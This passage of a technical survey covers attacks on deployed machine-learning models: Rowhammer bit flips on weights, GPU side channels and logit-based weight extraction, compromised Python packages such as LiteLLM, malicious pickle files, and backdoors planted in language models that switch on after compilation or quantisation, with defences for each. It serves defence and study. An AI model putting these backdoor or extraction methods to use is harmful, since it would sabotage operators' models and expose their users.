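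TFL reports setting up Rowhammer on the DDR3 machine and testing a DDR4 module. It describes how an attacker would place the model's pages on weak cells, but doesn't report how often the physical flips succeeded or what the model answered afterwards. The evidence for planted answers therefore still comes mostly from simulation, and the hardware involved is ordinary computer memory rather than data-centre GPU memory.

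*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, that an attacker with a remote login flipped one chosen bit of a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model in about 32 seconds, with complete reliability, and cut its accuracy from 73.5% to zero. But the paper doesn't name the memory module or describe any search for weak cells, and without such a search it is hard to see how the attacker could hit a chosen bit every time. Until another group repeats the result, it adds little evidence that such attacks work in practice.

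The attacker also has to know the weights, in the exact format the service uses. Anyone can download an open model, but a private model's weights would first have to leak. Some systems also make placement harder. Xu and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each input, may move weights in and out of memory while running. They did not test such a model.

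### Defences and the attacks that followed

Comparing a hash of the weights in memory with a known value would reveal any flip. Xu and colleagues consider this too much computation for models with billions of weights, though they give no measurements. An occasional check might still be worthwhile, because a flipped weight stays wrong until the machine reloads it. Checking every hour would limit the attack to about an hour, unless the attacker had also taken over the machine and faked the result.

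RADAR, an older defence, stores a short signature for each small group of weights and, while the model runs, disables any group that no longer matches. Liu and Chen re-ran progressive bit search against it, and all eight models still failed within 100 flips. RADAR also failed in every trial with random flips, but that test was hardly fair because, with 512 weights per group, about 70% of groups would have contained at least one flip and the defence would have disabled much of the model. Restoring each altered group from a clean copy would be better than disabling it, if the operator can keep that copy safe.

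A range limit rejects weights that are far larger than the others in their layer. It would catch the 32,768 in the first example, but SBFA's flips are designed to stay within the limit. Range limits also do little for 8-bit weights, because the quantization scale already keeps them within bounds.

Rakin and colleagues tried training a network to tolerate bit flips, much as developers train networks on adversarial examples, but this did not make it more robust. Among 93 million bits, the search could always find others to flip that the training had not covered.

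Extra check bits offer more general protection but take up memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* estimates that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 gigabytes to an 8-bit model with 7 billion weights, and verifying the check bytes would take additional time. Protecting only the most sensitive 3.1% to 5.3% of weights added much less overhead and increased the number of flips an attacker needed. But partial protection has failed to stop attacks on language models. When Guo and colleagues excluded the most vulnerable part of Llama-3.1-8B from the SBFA search, they still found 18 single flips that ruined the model. When TFL could search all of Qwen3-8B, it needed three flips in INT8 and four in BF16. Protecting the output layer raised these numbers to 17 in INT8 but only five in BF16.

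*SANAI* (2026) hides the check bits inside the weights, so they need no separate storage. A secret key determines which weights share a set of check bits, which should make it harder for an attacker to concentrate more errors in one group of weights than the code can repair. With errors injected at a rate of 8%, the protected Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 8.32, compared with about a million for the unprotected model. In that test, the weights carrying the check bits had no errors. Accuracy dropped sooner when some of the check bits were stored in the protected layers.

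Liu and Chen's own defence makes individual weights matter less. It multiplies the activations x by a matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose, Qᵀ, before storing them. Because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, the answer stays the same apart from rounding:

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

The matrix spreads each large activation over many positions. Spreading a 6 evenly over two positions gives about 4.24 in each, and over 1,024 positions about 0.19. A flip in any one weight then does much less harm. Six of the eight protected models survived 100 chosen flips, and the other two failed after 79 and 99 flips. On an H200 GPU, the defence added 5.2% to 14.1% to the time to process a prompt, 0.5% to 9.8% to the time to generate each token, and less than 0.6% to storage.

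A simpler rotation, which other researchers designed to improve quantisation, also kept five of the eight models working through all 100 flips, so some operators may already have much of this protection without knowing it. But Liu and Chen allowed the attacker to flip only the main 8-bit weights. Their defence does not cover the scales, the normalisation weights or the table that turns tokens into numbers, and they cite earlier attacks on the scales and the table. They also calculate that an attacker who knew the defence would need thousands of flips to recreate one of the original one-bit failures, but such an attacker could look for a new failure instead.

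## What can hardware leak about a model and its users?

An attacker who wants to flip chosen bits in a private model first needs a copy of its weights, and the hardware that runs the model may leak information about them. A side channel is information that a computation gives away through its timing, power use, emissions or leftover memory. Researchers have used side channels to recover a chatbot's replies, the structure of a network, a user's input and the length of a prompt. Papers describe many of these results as "extraction" or "stealing", which can lead readers to overestimate what an attacker obtained. GPUBreach copied a language model's weights by letting the attacker read GPU memory directly, rather than through a side channel.

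### What queries alone can recover

Someone without access to the hardware can still learn about a model by sending it questions. The simplest approach is to train a second model on its answers, which copies the first model's behaviour but not its weights.

Some interfaces reveal more, such as those that expose logits. The last layer of a language model turns a list h of d activations into logits as z = Wh, where W has one row per token and d columns. Suppose there are only three tokens, d is 1, and W is (2, 1, −1). An activation of 2 gives the logits (4, 2, −2), and an activation of −3 gives (−6, −3, 3). Every set of logits is a multiple of the same list, so an attacker who sees a few of them learns that d is 1 and what the proportions of W are. In a real model, the attacker collects more than d sets of logits and counts the independent directions in which they vary to find d. The same logits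 also determine W up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada (d = 1,024) and Babbage (d = 2,048), for under $20 in queries. The attack revealed nothing about the weights in earlier layers. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, but the algebra still applies to any service that returns enough information to reconstruct full logits.

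An operator can log queries, limit their rate and close a suspicious account. But a side-channel attacker takes measurements through another program or a probe, so the service's log shows only ordinary requests. The attacker may not need an account with the service, although a cloud provider would still know who rented the machine.

### Data left in GPU memory

GPU kernels keep frequently used data in local memory, a small, fast region inside each compute unit. Some GPUs don't clear this memory before another program's kernel starts. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, showed that an attacker can read the leftover data with only an ordinary program on the same machine.

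The researchers demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The card has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, about 5.5 megabytes in total. The victim was chatting with a 7-billion-weight model in llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine. Because the model has about 33 layers and each layer refills the local memory, the attacker could collect about 181 megabytes per query.

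About 80 megabytes of the leaked data was weights. This was far too little to rebuild the model, but the researchers assumed it was enough to identify which public model the victim had downloaded. The attacker could then download the same model to obtain W. The victim's GPU kept all of h, only about 4 kilobytes, in local memory. Multiplying W by the stolen h gave the logits, and from them the next token of the reply.

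The attack therefore recovered the model's reply, but not the prompt or the weights of a private model. In this form it works only with public models, because the attacker needs a copy of W. The stolen text had some repeated, missing and wrong words but was easy to follow. The researchers also replaced llama.cpp's routine for the last multiplication with a more conventional one that keeps h in local memory. They say a more complex attack would work without this change.

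Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the flaw on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it on some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and a test of Intel hardware found no leak. Earlier research had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

Only some of the affected devices had fixes when the report came out in January 2024. Imagination had released a fix in December, and Qualcomm had patched some devices. Apple said that its A17 and M3 chips were fixed, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked. AMD's devices were still affected and the company was considering what to do, though Google included mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in its ChromeOS updates. Anyone running a model on an older device from these vendors should check whether it has received a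 fix.

### Electromagnetic signals from an edge accelerator

A chip's electrical currents create an electromagnetic field that changes as the chip works. Different layers of a network produce different patterns in this field, which a probe close to the chip can record. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used these patterns to work out the structure of models on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for running models on devices instead of servers.

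This attack requires physical access to the device and laboratory equipment. The team removed the cooling fan and heat sink, then used a motorised table to scan the chip for the spot with the clearest signal. They recorded the signal with an oscilloscope and a device that recognises the start of a computation. They also assumed the attacker could feed inputs to the hidden model and run other models on the same board.

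Each layer has about 5,500 plausible combinations of type, size and settings. A layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, so testing every combination for two layers together would take about 31 million recordings. The team instead solved one layer at a time, which takes only about 11,000 recordings for two layers. They ran every candidate for the first layer, kept the one whose signal best matched the hidden model's, and then held it fixed while trying every candidate for the second. At roughly three hours per layer, a 28-layer network takes three and a half days, and the largest network tested, with 242 layers, takes about a month.

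Across 18 vision models, the recovered settings were 99.91% correct on average. In one of the errors, the attack read a layer with 965 neurons as having 963. The attack recovers architecture but no weights, so a thief would still have to train the copy or get the weights another way.

The accuracy figure also leaves out part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of earlier layers, and the team assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly. The team could identify some connections by setting chosen weights in the hidden model to zero, but they did not show how an attacker would do this on a real device.

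*Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, used electromagnetic measurements of the same Edge TPU to recover the model's input, which on an edge device might be a medical image. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that GPUs in edge devices leak weights. Pankner and colleagues consider attacks that need this kind of physical access infeasible in data centres. That seems right for an outsider, but a technician who services the servers could get close enough, and some attacks on confidential computing start with physical access to a server's memory bus.

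### Delays between programs on the same GPU

Programs that run at the same time on one GPU share its memory and can slow each other down. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) shows that refresh management, a defence against Rowhammer, creates a side channel through such delays. The hardware keeps one activation count for each section of a memory bank, adds every program's activations to it, and briefly blocks the section when the count gets too high. A spy program that keeps reading its own data in the same section can therefore tell from a long delay that the victim program has been active there.

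The spy timed reads across 64 banks, and the team turned the timings into images showing how busy each bank was over time. They trained an image classifier on these images to recognise what the victim was running. On four GeForce cards, it identified which of 20 programs was running with F1 scores of 88.6% to 95.4%. (F1 combines how often the classifier's guesses are right with the share of real cases it finds.) It also recognised which of 40 animated characters the victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with F1 scores of 94.3% to 98.3%.

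This attack did not recover prompts, architecture or weights. The 20 programs were benchmarks and NVIDIA's code samples, not language models, and the classifier had been trained on recordings of each. A real attacker would also come across programs they had never recorded.

The victim and the spy must run at the same time, which the team arranged with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. The delay is no longer visible about three microseconds after blocking starts, so the spy would probably miss it if the GPU switched between programs instead of running them together. In the paper, two cooperating programs used the delays to send each other messages at over 50 kilobytes a second, but a spy cannot take data from an unwilling victim that fast.

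Timing can also reveal a model's architecture. The 2026 survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes an earlier attack, Leaky DNN, that inferred the types and order of a network's layers from delays when a shared GPU switched between programs.

### Results on data-centre GPUs

With Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), each partition of a data-centre card has its own compute units, cache and memory channels. This separation should prevent one customer from slowing another down, but two teams found in 2026 that activity in one partition can still affect another in some ways.

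*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a timing attack between partitions of an H100 GPU. Launching a kernel triggers a memory barrier, an operation that keeps memory accesses in the right order. The barrier also slows one type of read in other partitions, so a spy who times those reads can track the victim's kernel launches. The spy can identify the language model because launch patterns differ between models. The patterns also differ between reading the prompt and writing the reply, and the length of each phase indicates the number of tokens.

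NVIDIA states in its documentation that its confidential computing design mitigates cache attacks, including when combined with MIG. The researchers could not test the combination because NVIDIA had not released the driver for it.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes another leak on the GH200, a module that joins a CPU to a GPU of the H100's generation. The driver moves frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. Customers in different partitions share this driver, so one customer's activity delays another's data. A spy could use these delays to identify, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models was running. Accuracy was 72% when the classifier was trained on one provider's machine and tested on another's, compared with 5% for guessing.

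The test across providers relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. A service that loads its model once and runs it for weeks would give a spy few chances to observe that burst. The spy also estimated the number of tokens, with an average error of 4.6, but this test used only 20 prompts, one small model and one request at a time. Busy services process many requests together, which would probably make individual prompts much harder to measure.

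| Route | What the attacker needs | Learned about the user | Learned about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to OpenAI models | An account | Nothing | The last layer's weights, up to an unknown matrix |
| Leftover memory on an AMD card | A program on the same GPU | The reply | Fragments of weights, to identify a public model |
| Kurian and colleagues' electromagnetic attack on an Edge TPU | The opened device and laboratory equipment | Nothing | Most of the architecture, but no weights |
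| Refresh delays on GeForce cards | A program running at the same moment | Which known program or 3D character | Nothing |
| Barrier delays on an H100 | A program in another partition | Approximate token counts | Which known model |
| Migration delays on a GH200 | A program in another partition | Approximate token counts | Which known model |

### Defences and their costs

Clearing local memory after every kernel stops the LeftoverLocals attack, provided no other kernel can run first. Trail of Bits found that the open-source Mesa driver for AMD cards cleared the memory with a separate kernel, so an attacker's kernel could run between the victim's kernel and the clearing one. Users can edit their kernels to overwrite the data, but the code is often deep inside libraries, and a compiler may remove writes that seem to have no purpose. Trail of Bits says that clearing reduces speed but does not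 measure by how much. NVIDIA and Intel GPUs already appear to clear this memory, which suggests that the slowdown is acceptable.

Exclusive use of a GPU prevents attacks from other programs on the same card, though the provider still has to clear the card's memory between customers. An H100 supports up to seven MIG partitions, so a customer whose work fits in one would have to pay for the whole card and leave part of it unused. Exclusive use of one GPU may not be enough in a machine with several. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a side channel through the link between GPUs, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes one through the host's memory. A customer worried about these channels would have to rent the whole machine.

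Metal shielding weakens the signal that reaches a probe outside a device, but it adds weight and can make cooling harder. It also does little against someone who can open the device, as the TPUXtract team did. Kurian and colleagues suggest adding dummy operations between layers or running other work at the same time to obscure the pattern in the signal. They did not measure the overhead, but the extra operations would use time and power.

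Cryptographic software often protects keys with constant-time execution, which makes a computation take the same time whatever the secret is. A language service could similarly hide the length of its replies by always generating the maximum number of tokens. If the maximum were 1,000 and the average reply 200, it would generate five times as many tokens. The fixed length would not necessarily hide which model was running, since different models launch different kernels.

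*CloakLM* (2026) proposes disguising the layout of GPU memory to make a model harder to copy. This seems more useful against an attacker who can read memory, as in GPUBreach, than against one who measures delays.

*PAGE404* recommends giving each partition its own migration counters and isolating its use of the driver, which would require changes to both hardware and software. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software can already give each customer a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors like the one in the GH200. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It says that the leak is coarse-grained and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its high-speed link. The paper responds that the attack does not need a shared link. A model's name and a token count are coarse-grained information, but the paper also describes a way to estimate,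 to within 5%, how many times a victim accessed a region of memory.

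## What can enter through packages, model files and compilers?

Renting a whole machine keeps other customers' programs off it, but the customer still has to install software and a model. An attacker who tampers with a package, model file or compiler can get malicious code or altered weights onto the machine without altering its hardware. Many of these attacks are ordinary software intrusions. Others leave the model file unaltered and change what the machine computes, much as an altered chip does.

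### Two compromised packages

Python developers usually install packages with pip, which downloads them from the Python Package Index (PyPI). In December 2022, an attacker used a technique called dependency confusion to get malicious code into PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions released every day. The builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip gave it precedence over PyTorch's version.

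According to PyTorch, Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. It collected environment variables (which often contain passwords), the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find websites. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it could not have taken a large model's weights. The code ran only when a program imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, and the stable releases were unaffected. In its notice, PyTorch did not report how many people installed the package. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. The victims could not check this, so replacing their keys was still sensible.

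Triton is a compiler that generates GPU kernels. This attacker only wanted files, but a different payload in the same package could have altered the model's arithmetic without changing its weights, as the Rowhammer attack on cuBLAS did.

The attack on Ultralytics, a popular package for detecting objects in images, came through the project's release system. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four malicious versions from December 2024: 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. The project built its releases on GitHub, using a cache of stored files to save time. The attacker tampered with the cache, and the project's normal workflow then packed the malicious code into the first malicious releases. For the later ones, the attacker used an old PyPI access token that nobody had revoked.

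Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the compromised Ultralytics releases installed XMRig, which mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The releases were available for over 12 hours. According to Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, users noticed that version 8.3.41 on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and one reported a processor running at 100%. Code that only made the detector miss certain objects would not have used enough processing power to be noticed this way.

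### LiteLLM, compromised twice in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to language models from many providers. It often holds the access keys for all of these providers, which makes it an attractive target.

In the first compromise, in March, the attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source security scanner. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the Trivy breach exposed an access token, which the attackers used to publish LiteLLM releases that stole passwords and keys. Users downloaded these releases more than 119,000 times. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, whereas LiteLLM (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure seems more reliable because PyPI runs the index and published a breakdown of the timing. It also estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's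 *Security Update* says its official container image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

LiteLLM then started signing its container images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But in the week of the second attack, it had temporarily widened publishing rights so that two engineers could release fixes every day.

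The second attack came on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces it to a configuration file that the company had accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, the attacker used the key to obtain a token that gave control of all the project's code repositories.

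The malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and in container images for slightly longer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Martin cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads from the security company Wiz. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) describes malware that stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers. It ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. A second component regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of a server from which to download more code.

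Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials within hours to find out which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

A developer can avoid installing a new release automatically by using a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes pip ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have protected developers from both LiteLLM attacks. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports that a Japanese security service with a three-day delay had no affected users in October. The same cooldown might not have stopped the malicious torchtriton, which was available for about five days. Cooldowns also delay urgent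 security fixes unless the developer makes exceptions, and they only help if someone else finds the malware during the wait.

### Model files that run code

A model file can also carry malicious code. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of these instructions can call a Python function by name. A normal model file uses this to create the arrays that hold the weights, but a malicious one can call a function that runs a system command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model processes any input, and has the same access to the machine as the program that loads the file.

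Many older PyTorch models are pickle files inside a zip archive. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has allowed only a limited set of functions by default. Earlier versions offered this restricted mode as an option, but a flaw let a specially made file run code despite the restriction.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes the instructions. The file starts with a short header that gives each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no function calls to carry out, so opening the file can't run an attacker's code unless the loader has a bug. This protection covers only the weights file. Some models also come with Python files, which run if the user turns on the "trust remote code" option.

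Counts of malicious models depend heavily on the detection method. Protect AI, a security company that scans public models on Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories. But an automated scanner can flag a risky function call that the file's author included for a harmless reason. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter search that decoded the files and traced what their code would do. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 0.013%.

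The smaller figure is probably closer to the number of deliberate attacks, but it leaves out any the search missed. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. Their creator had compressed them in an unusual format and put the malicious code at the start of the pickle data. The rest of the data was broken, so loading failed, but only after the code had run.

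Safetensors also doesn't protect against weights that make a model misbehave. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model, GPT-J-6B, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. The edit changed only the weights, which safetensors would store like any others. Such an edit is an attack on the model itself, unlike a malicious pickle file, which is a software attack delivered in a model file.

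### Backdoors that appear at compilation

A deep learning compiler turns a model's layers into a program for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this step. The compiler inserts a few operations that work like a hardware trojan's trigger and payload. When the input contains a stored pattern, they replace the model's output with the attacker's.

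The compiler adds the backdoor, so inspecting the training data or the original model would not reveal it. The backdoor does not depend on the weights, and the compiler could add it to every model it processes. Someone could find it by examining the compiled program, but that program is long, machine-generated and difficult to read. Tests with ordinary inputs would probably miss the backdoor, as they would a hardware trojan, but an owner who knows about it can remove it by recompiling the model with a clean compiler.

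*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilers merge and reorder calculations to make a model faster, which causes small rounding differences like those between GPUs. The attacker prepares a model so that a trigger has no effect until these differences are introduced by compilation. In tests with six models, three compilers and two types of hardware, the compiled models responded to the trigger on every input that contained it and kept their normal accuracy.

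The same paper examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found triggers for 31 of them that worked only after compilation, though nobody had planted them. A difference between the original and compiled versions therefore doesn't prove an attack. Installing a clean copy of the compiler wouldn't help against a planted backdoor of this kind, because the attacker puts it in the model file.

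### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantisation gives an attacker another way to hide a backdoor, because many weights round to the same stored integer. The road-sign reader from the earlier example reports "stop" when its score is above zero. If its weights are now (0.44, −0.36), the input (2, 2) scores 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16, and the reader correctly reports a stop sign. Quantisation with a scale of 0.1 stores these weights as the integers 4 and −4, which the chip reads back as 0.4 and −0.4. The same input then scores zero, so the reader misses the sign.

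*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on language models that takes effect when a user quantises the model. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and quantises it. They then work out how far each full-precision weight can move without changing the integer it is quantised to. Finally, they train the full-precision model to behave well again while keeping every weight within those limits. A user who tests the published model finds nothing wrong, but quantising it brings back the bad behaviour.

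A 2025 follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, extended the attack to GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses. GGUF's quantisation methods are more complex, and the attacker can only estimate the limits for each weight, but the attack still worked on three language models. The difference between the original and quantised versions reached 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85 for inserting chosen content into replies, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

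The 2024 study found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them could disrupt the attack, because some weights then round to different integers. Testing the quantised model itself is also worthwhile, but it will reveal the attack only if the tests cover the behaviour the attacker planted.

| What the attacker alters | What an inspection of the original shows | What runs | Repair |
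|---|---|---|---|
| A package during its build | Clean source code | The program plus the attacker's code | Rebuild the machine and replace its keys |
| A pickle file | A hidden function call, if the scanner recognises it | The attacker's code, during loading | Rebuild the machine and replace its keys |
| Weights in a safetensors file | The altered weights, with no code | The same weights | Get a clean model |
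| The compiler | A clean model | The model plus a hidden check | Recompile with a clean compiler |
| A model designed to change when quantised or compiled | A model that behaves well | A version that misbehaves | Get a clean model |
| The chip | A clean model and clean software | Altered arithmetic | Replace the chip |

A malicious compiler is the software attack here most like a hardware trojan, because both leave the model file clean and can affect every model that passes through them. Quantisation attacks start in the model file, like weight backdoors, but scanning that file may not reveal the behaviour customers will see after quantisation.

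### What signatures and build records can establish

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, but the user also has to know whose key it is. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which developers manage their own keys. OpenNET's *Каталог PyPI внедрил новую систему проверки подлинности пакетов* reports that developers had used 1,069 such keys since 2020. An audit could confirm only 36% of them, and those keys covered 0.3% of the signed files.

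PyPI has replaced this system with attestations, a type of provenance record that describes how a package was published. (A GPU's attestation describes the device.) When a project publishes from GitHub, the attestation links the package to a repository, a build workflow and the exact version of the source code. Short-lived keys sign the record, and a public log makes later tampering visible.

After the Ultralytics attack, these records showed investigators that the first malicious releases had come through the project's real workflow, which suggested that the attacker had compromised the source code or the build rather than used a stolen token. The second round of releases had no attestations, which was a warning sign. But a user who checked the first releases would have found a valid record for a package that contained a cryptocurrency miner.

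LiteLLM's October release went wrong in a similar way. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The container image's build record gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily have overlooked the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the record with the expected name would have caught it.

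A software bill of materials lists the packages and versions in a product. After the October attack, a company with accurate lists could have quickly found every system that contained LiteLLM 1.107.0. During the attack, though, the same list would have shown an apparently normal component. A model bill of materials lists a model's base weights, training datasets and licences. It can help an operator trace a model that turns out to have a backdoor, but it usually relies on what the supplier chose to declare. Neither list records how the software or model behaves.

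Reproducible builds provide a stronger check. If the same source code and tools always produce an identical file, an outsider can rebuild a package and compare the result with the published one. ITmedia reports that the LiteLLM packages contained three files missing from the tagged source code on GitHub, which a rebuild would have exposed. The check might not have helped with torchtriton, because the attacker controlled the whole package and could have published matching malicious source code.

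Rebuilding with a malicious compiler also reproduces its backdoor. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the login program and adds the backdoor-inserting code to any new copy of the compiler, even when the compiler's source code is clean. Rebuilding with a second, independent compiler can reveal such tampering, unless both compilers have the same backdoor.

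An operator can often check that a supplier quantised a model as claimed by repeating the conversion with the same tool, settings and original file. Training is much harder to repeat. It can require thousands of GPUs and data that the developer won't share, and small differences in rounding can lead to different final weights. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on the developer's account of how a large model was trained. Even an exact repeat would not show that the model is safe, because poisoned data would produce the same backdoor again.

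## Which attackers could use these routes, and which routes have been used?

Someone who can tamper with a Python package usually can't alter a chip, and vice versa. Which attacker an operator should worry about most therefore depends on where the model runs and who can reach it. For most operators, someone with access to the software or the machine is a greater concern than a chipmaker. States have tampered with computer hardware on its way to customers, but nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a deployed AI accelerator.

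### Grading attackers by their resources

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of attackers' operational capacity (OC). Each level describes the resources behind a single operation and includes the capabilities of all lower levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
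| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few top priorities |

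The budgets exclude resources the attacker already has. An OC4 operation also has legal cover and can intercept communications, and an OC5 operation can use access that a state has built up over decades. RAND points out that one more attack therefore costs a state much less than developing it from nothing.

The levels come from a RAND study of how attackers might steal weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and left out attacks that alter a model or take it offline. Because the levels describe attackers' resources rather than their aims, they can also be used to grade sabotage, though RAND's experts did not do this.

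### Six attackers compared

RAND did not grade the six attackers below either. The levels in the table are rough estimates based on the attacks described in earlier sections.

| Attacker | What they can change | What they must know about the model | Likely cost | Chance of being traced | Plausible aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Their own inputs | Nothing to send queries; the weights help in making adversarial examples | OC1 to OC2 | High if the service logs accounts and queries | Get wrong answers or copy the model's behaviour |
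| Co-tenant | Bits in the memory of a vulnerable card | Nothing to crash the card or attack the host; the exact weights to choose which bits to flip | OC2 to OC3 | Medium, since the provider knows who rented the card but flips look like faults | Steal data, take over the machine or cause an outage |
| Package or model supplier | The software or weights they supply | Nothing to steal keys; the weights to plant a backdoor in an existing model | OC1 to OC3 | High for the malicious file, lower for the person behind it | Steal keys or plant a backdoor |
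| Insider or data-centre operator | Almost anything on the machines they manage | Nothing in advance, since they can often read the weights | OC3, mainly because of their position | High if someone else keeps the logs | Copy weights, read prompts or sabotage the service |
| Someone with brief physical access | Firmware, cables and attached devices | Nothing to plant spying equipment; the weights to load a backdoor | OC2 to OC4 | High in a guarded data centre, low for a camera on a street | Gain lasting access or replace the model |
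| Chip designer or foundry | The circuitry | Nothing for a trojan that acts after a set count; the exact weights for most image-triggered backdoors | OC4 to OC5, or less for an employee already in place | Low until someone finds the circuit, then higher | Sabotage or spy on a valuable target |

The cost of physical access depends mostly on the target. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Getting that cable into a guarded server room might cost far more.

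How hard it is to alter a chip depends on whether the attacker already has a role in making it. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a tiny trojan that switches on once it has stored enough electric charge, and said that a single employee of a chip factory could plant one like it. A foreign agency would first have to recruit that employee, while a government could order a factory on its own territory to cooperate. RAND notes that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. The OC4 to OC5 estimate is for an outsider, and would be too high for a government that can give such orders.

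Users noticed the malicious Ultralytics release quickly, but that did not identify the attacker. With a hardware trojan, the main difficulty is detecting it. Investigators who found one could compare the chip with the design files from each stage to see where the extra circuit first appeared, if every company involved was willing to share its files.

### Where NIST puts hardware

The NIST taxonomy discussed earlier leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity, but it does cover the use of hardware to steal models. Under model extraction, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cite one study that recovered simple networks from electromagnetic signals and another that used Rowhammer to help extract larger image networks. They don't discuss using Rowhammer to corrupt a model, so an operator who looked up the term there could conclude that bit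 flips threaten only the secrecy of the weights.

Their terms for what an attacker knows are useful for the third column of the table. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries. A gray-box attack is anything in between. The trojan that caused stop signs to be misread is a gray-box attack, because its designers needed the exact weights but not the training data.

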